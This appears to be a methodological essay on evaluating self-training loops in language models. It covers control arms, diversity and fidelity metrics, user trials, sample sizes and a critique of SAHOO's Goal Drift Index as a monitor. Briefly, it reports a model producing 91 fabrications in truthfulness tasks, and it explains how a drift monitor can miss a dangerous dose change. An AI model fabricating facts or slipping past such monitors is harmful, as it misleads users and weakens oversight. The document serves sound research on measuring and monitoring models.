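Before training starts, the researchers would collect human writing, problems and realistic tasks, because text collected later may contain model writing. An outside group would keep this material sealed until the last generation. If the researchers saw the scores earlier, they might stop at whichever generation did best, and the test would become another selection rule. They would use a separate, open set to decide when to stop.

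Many of the questions should require written answers, because multiple-choice scores can fail to show differences between methods. In one of Jiao and Xiong's comparisons, three ways of choosing synthetic data improved multiple-choice scores by similar amounts, between 3.8% and 4.8%. On tests that required written answers, random selection improved scores by 4.7%, the second-best method by 6.3% and the best by 16.9%. About three-quarters of the gap between the best two came from a single reading test, SQuAD, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

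The researchers would score each skill separately, and add pass@k where software can check the answers. They should announce the main comparisons in advance, because testing 20 independent skills at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the loop changes nothing.

### Comparing changes between arms

The effect of a loop on any score is

(loop after − loop before) − (control after − control before).

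Here is an invented example:

| Invented scores | Before | After the loop | After the control | Effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 72 | 66 | 12 − 6 = +6 |
| Users' task completion | 70 | 64 | 71 | −6 − 1 = −7 |

Without the control, we would credit the loop with 12 points in mathematics, although half of that gain would have come from any training of the same length. We would also slightly underestimate the harm to users, who would have done a little better if the model had trained on human data.

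Both arms start from the same model, so the effect is the difference between their final scores. The starting score still helps us interpret the effect. If the loop's users had finished at 70, the effect would be −1, but they would be no worse off than before.

The +6 and −7 don't add up to a net loss of 1, because the two scores measure different things.

### Three ways to measure variety

The distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in a set of texts by the total number of n-grams. If a model writes "the dog barked" twice, its output contains four two-word sequences but only two different ones, so it scores 0.5. If the second text is instead "the hound howled", the score rises to 1, although the meaning has hardly changed.

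Length also affects the score, because common phrases recur in longer texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that cutting news summaries to equal length changed which models ranked as more diverse. Researchers should therefore compare samples of the same length.

Embedding distance responds to meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that mean similar things. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) defines variety as the average, over all pairs of texts, of

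(1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine between the two lists. Two texts with the same embedding get a distance of 0.

An average like this becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Suppose texts fall into m equally common kinds, and we count the distance as 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. Two texts drawn at random belong to different kinds with probability 1 − 1/m, which is therefore the average distance. If a model's output goes from 100 kinds to 50, the average falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

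Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would fall by half in this case. For n texts, we fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is an effective number of different texts. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 if the texts are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. With s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

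If the texts fall into completely different kinds, each nonzero eigenvalue is one kind's share of the texts. With 90 texts of one kind and 10 of another, the score is about 1.4, because the second kind is uncommon.

This weighting makes the Vendi score poor at detecting the loss of rare cases. Suppose ten kinds of report make up 99% of a hospital's records in equal shares, and an eleventh makes up the remaining 1%. The score is 10.3. If the model stops writing the eleventh kind, the score falls to 10, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise.

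The score also tends to rise with the number of texts. The seed pool that Yu and colleagues used scored 20.0 and the most varied model-written set scored 29.1, but the pool had 175 texts and the model-written set had 1,000.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures. Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one aspect of variety (the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how unlike the topics were) rose in five steps. Then they checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the texts, averaged a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score averaged 0.77. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than both, and they advise against using it. Its accuracy also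 depended on the embedding model, so a study should repeat its measurements with more than one.

### Nonsense also counts as variety

Random strings of words rarely repeat an n-gram, and they can score well on the embedding measures too. A training loop whose outputs are getting worse may therefore appear to gain variety, as happened in three of Liu and Han's models. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity* recommends checking that texts meet a basic standard of quality before measuring their diversity.

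Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured the diversity of model-written programs, counting only valid ones. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced an output for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input. The score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by 32.

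When diversity was measured by embedding distance instead, a base model looked the most varied, even though very few of its programs ran. When the measure also accounted for validity, preference-tuned models scored higher than base models. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models trained only by imitation, but their higher rate of valid programs more than made up for this. A study of self-training should report diversity both with validity included and among valid outputs alone, because a training loop can give users more good options in total while making those options more alike.

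Shypula and colleagues also define a version that compares programs in pairs. It counts a working program and a broken one as completely different, so a model can raise its score by writing broken programs. A model that writes 32 copies of one working program scores 0. If 16 of those copies break, 256 of the 496 pairs count as different and the score rises to 0.52. A model whose 32 programs all work and split equally between two behaviours gets the same score. Counting distinct valid behaviours avoids this problem.

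More variety isn't always better for readers either. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compared 250 machine-written texts with human ones. People tended to rate a text higher the closer its variety was to the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with only 0.15 for coherence. The ratings covered overall quality, so readers may have disliked repetition. Still, the variety in the control arm's human data seems a better target than the highest possible variety score.

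### Separate scores for fidelity and diversity

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, published in July, compare a set of texts with a reference set and give it two scores. Fidelity measures how closely the texts resemble something in the reference, and diversity measures how fully they cover it. Each text is a point given by its embedding, and the scores use three distances:

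- N is the average distance from a text to its nearest reference text.
- W is the average distance the texts would have to move, by the shortest route, to match the whole reference set in the right proportions.
- κ is the average distance between two random reference texts.

The scores are

fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

Suppose half the reference texts are about algebra and half are about geometry. All texts on the same subject sit at one point, and the two points are 1 apart, so κ is 0.5. If a model writes only about algebra, every text it writes matches a reference text, so N is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half of the model's texts would have to move a distance of 1 to cover geometry, so W is 0.5 and diversity is e^(−1), or 0.37.

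Suppose the model writes gibberish, with half the texts at distance 1 from algebra and farther from geometry, and the other half at distance 1 from geometry and farther from algebra. N and W are both 1, so diversity is a perfect 1, but fidelity is 0.14. Reporting diversity without fidelity would make this model look ideal.

To see whether the scores predict training results, the researchers made seven sets of school mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 write many variations on 0.1% to 10% of the problems in GSM8K and used newer models to write the solutions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each set and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and −0.670 with fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

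The high correlation is weaker evidence for the diversity score than it appears, because the sets were built to differ in how many original problems they drew on. Any measure that rises with that number would also have predicted accuracy. The sets were also built to have similar fidelity, so differences in fidelity could not have predicted much. The experiment shows that the diversity score can detect a lack of variety before training, but not that it would work as well on sets with several faults at once.

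The researchers used a reference set that was also model-written, so that differences in style between human and model text wouldn't obscure differences in the problems. In a study of self-training, that choice could hide the losses the study is meant to detect. The reference should come from the sealed human data, and the control arm would show how much of any gap in style comes from the loop.

Any such score needs testing before it can be trusted. A different paper called *Position* (2025), subtitled "All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed", tested established pairs of these measures with simple checks, mostly on artificial data. One check removed whole clusters from the data, and another added an outlier. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar found that every measure failed many of the checks. The paper did not test the July 2026 scores, which are newer.

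Before a loop starts, researchers could run a similar check by deliberately damaging some human text. They could delete a tenth of the rare topics from one copy, repeat common passages in another and shuffle the words in a third. If a measure gives these copies the same score as the original, it won't reliably detect the same faults in model outputs.

### What happens to the people who use the model

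Experts can find faults that users miss, such as an omitted warning. They would see outputs from all the arms in random order, mixed with some human-written texts, without knowing the source of each. They would rate correctness, omissions and clarity separately, or edit each text until it was fit to use, as the physicians did with the discharge summaries. Two experts should judge each text, so that the researchers can measure how much the experts disagree.

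Researchers need a randomised trial to find out whether people will understand an answer and act on it correctly, because an expert can't tell this on their behalf. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with no AI, and experienced professionals graded the results. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about 8%.

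Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with their help did not rise with that computing power. So newer models saved people time without improving their work, and benchmarks of the models alone would not have shown this.

Merali suggests that users settle for work that is good enough. That may be right, but a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and the average grade with AI was well below 5. Many may have wanted to do better but not known which parts of the model's work to improve. The trial also can't isolate the effect of self-training, because the 13 models differed in size, age and training data. A trial with models from the three arms would remove those differences.

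*ChatBench* (2025) found a similar gap when people used a chat model to help them answer questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The model's accuracy when answering alone didn't predict how accurate people were with its help.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* offers a useful design for testing advice that people act on. It randomly gave 1,298 adults in the UK GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no assigned model. They read about a medical problem, imagined having it at home and chose what to do, from staying there to calling an ambulance. The researchers scored these choices against physicians' answers. The score depends on what a person decides after talking to the model, and the control group shows whether the model helped. But people who only imagine being ill may behave differently from patients.

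Preference votes, in which people choose between two answers, are much cheaper than trials, but voters often can't check the facts and may be swayed by length, confidence or flattery. In an invented example, 30% of voters always pick the longer answer, and the rest judge carefully and prefer the loop's answers 45% of the time. If the loop's answers are always longer, they win 61.5% of the votes (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45), even though the careful voters prefer the other answers more often.

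Comparing answers of similar length would reduce this bias. Researchers could also ask people to vote after trying to use the answer. If developers train a model on votes, those votes are no longer independent evidence of its usefulness.

### The drift index in SAHOO

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, published in March, offer a cheaper way to monitor a self-improving model. Their Goal Drift Index combines four measures of how far its answers have moved from those of the original model:

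GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part of the index is the distance between the embeddings of the old and new answers. The distributional part measures how far recent answers have shifted as a group. The structural part covers length and formatting, and the lexical part covers word frequencies. An index above 0.44 stops the process.

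The index uses human judgment only during calibration. People labelled whether sample answers had drifted substantially, and the researchers used those labels to set the weights and the threshold. People did not label whether the answers were useful. The calibration was also small, with six tasks according to one passage and 18 according to others.

The index measures only distance, so it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In an invented example, a model starts adding the steps a student needs, and the four parts, in the order of the formula, come to 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The index is 0.30. If the model instead changes a dose in a long answer from 5 mg to 50 mg, all four parts stay close to zero, so the dangerous change gets the lower score.

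The reported results show the same weakness. Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. Separate rule checks found 170 violations of explicit rules in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications, and none in the other two areas. Yet the average index was only slightly higher for truthfulness (0.35) than for programming (0.32) or mathematics (0.33).

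Each cycle also gave the model feedback in a new prompt without retraining it, so this was not a self-training loop in the sense used here. The paper's figures need checking too. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It also reports that 63 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations, but the standard formula for before-and-after comparisons gives about 87.

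Like learnable information gain, the index might work as a cheap alarm that tells people which outputs to read. It can't replace reading them.

### How large the samples must be

For two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of observations needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The table applies the formula to several invented losses, except in the third row, which uses the version for paired answers. The calculations don't account for variation between training runs.

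| Difference between control and loop | Needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Users complete 71% or 64% of tasks | 700 people |
| 60% or 55% correct on rare topics, with different questions for each arm | 1,500 questions |
| The same, but with shared questions on which the arms disagree 15% of the time | 470 questions |
| A case found in 1 of 1,000 outputs becomes half as common | 47,000 outputs |
| The same case becomes 20% less common | 350,000 outputs |
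| 100 rare cases, found in 1 of 100 outputs altogether, become 20% less common | 35,000 outputs |

A small drop in how often a model mentions one rare case is very hard to detect in ordinary outputs. Pooling many rare cases helps, provided the researchers choose them before seeing the results. Asking the model about rare topics directly takes less effort, but it tests whether the model can recall something when asked. A model might pass that test and yet no longer mention the topic unprompted, which matters because a doctor who doesn't know that a report omits a fracture won't ask about it.

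Software would have to search the larger samples, and its mistakes matter when the target is rare. If a detector wrongly flags 1 output in 1,000, it produces as many false alarms as there are real examples of a case that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. If the real case then becomes half as common, the total number of flags falls by only a quarter.

Researchers who have access to a model's probabilities can often use less data. They could give every arm the same sealed passages about rare subjects and compare the probabilities of the words that carry the rare facts. If the average difference between two arms is a tenth of its standard deviation across passages, about 780 passages are enough to detect it. Averaging over all the words, as perplexity does, would make the difference harder to detect.

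### What each view predicts

| Result compared with the control arm | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Both loops fall further behind with each generation, on tested skills as well as rare cases and users' results | Self-training degrades models unless they keep getting new human data |
| The unchecked arm gets worse, but the checked arm at least matches the control on everything | Self-training is safe with human data and outside checks |
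| The checked arm does better on the skills its verifier tests, but its users do worse | Self-training improves what developers measure at the expense of what they don't |

The last pattern would need to appear across several runs and on tasks chosen in advance. A fall in variety wouldn't be enough to show that the model had become less useful if the people using it did just as well, because some narrowing only removes bad answers. A loss of rare cases would be more serious, because the people in a trial may never need the missing knowledge even though other users do.

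The second view is the hardest to confirm, because failing to find a loss doesn't mean there isn't one. To support it, the study would have to rule out any loss large enough to matter. If 70% of users complete their tasks in both arms, the study would need about 1,300 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points, and about 8,200 per arm for a loss of 2 points.
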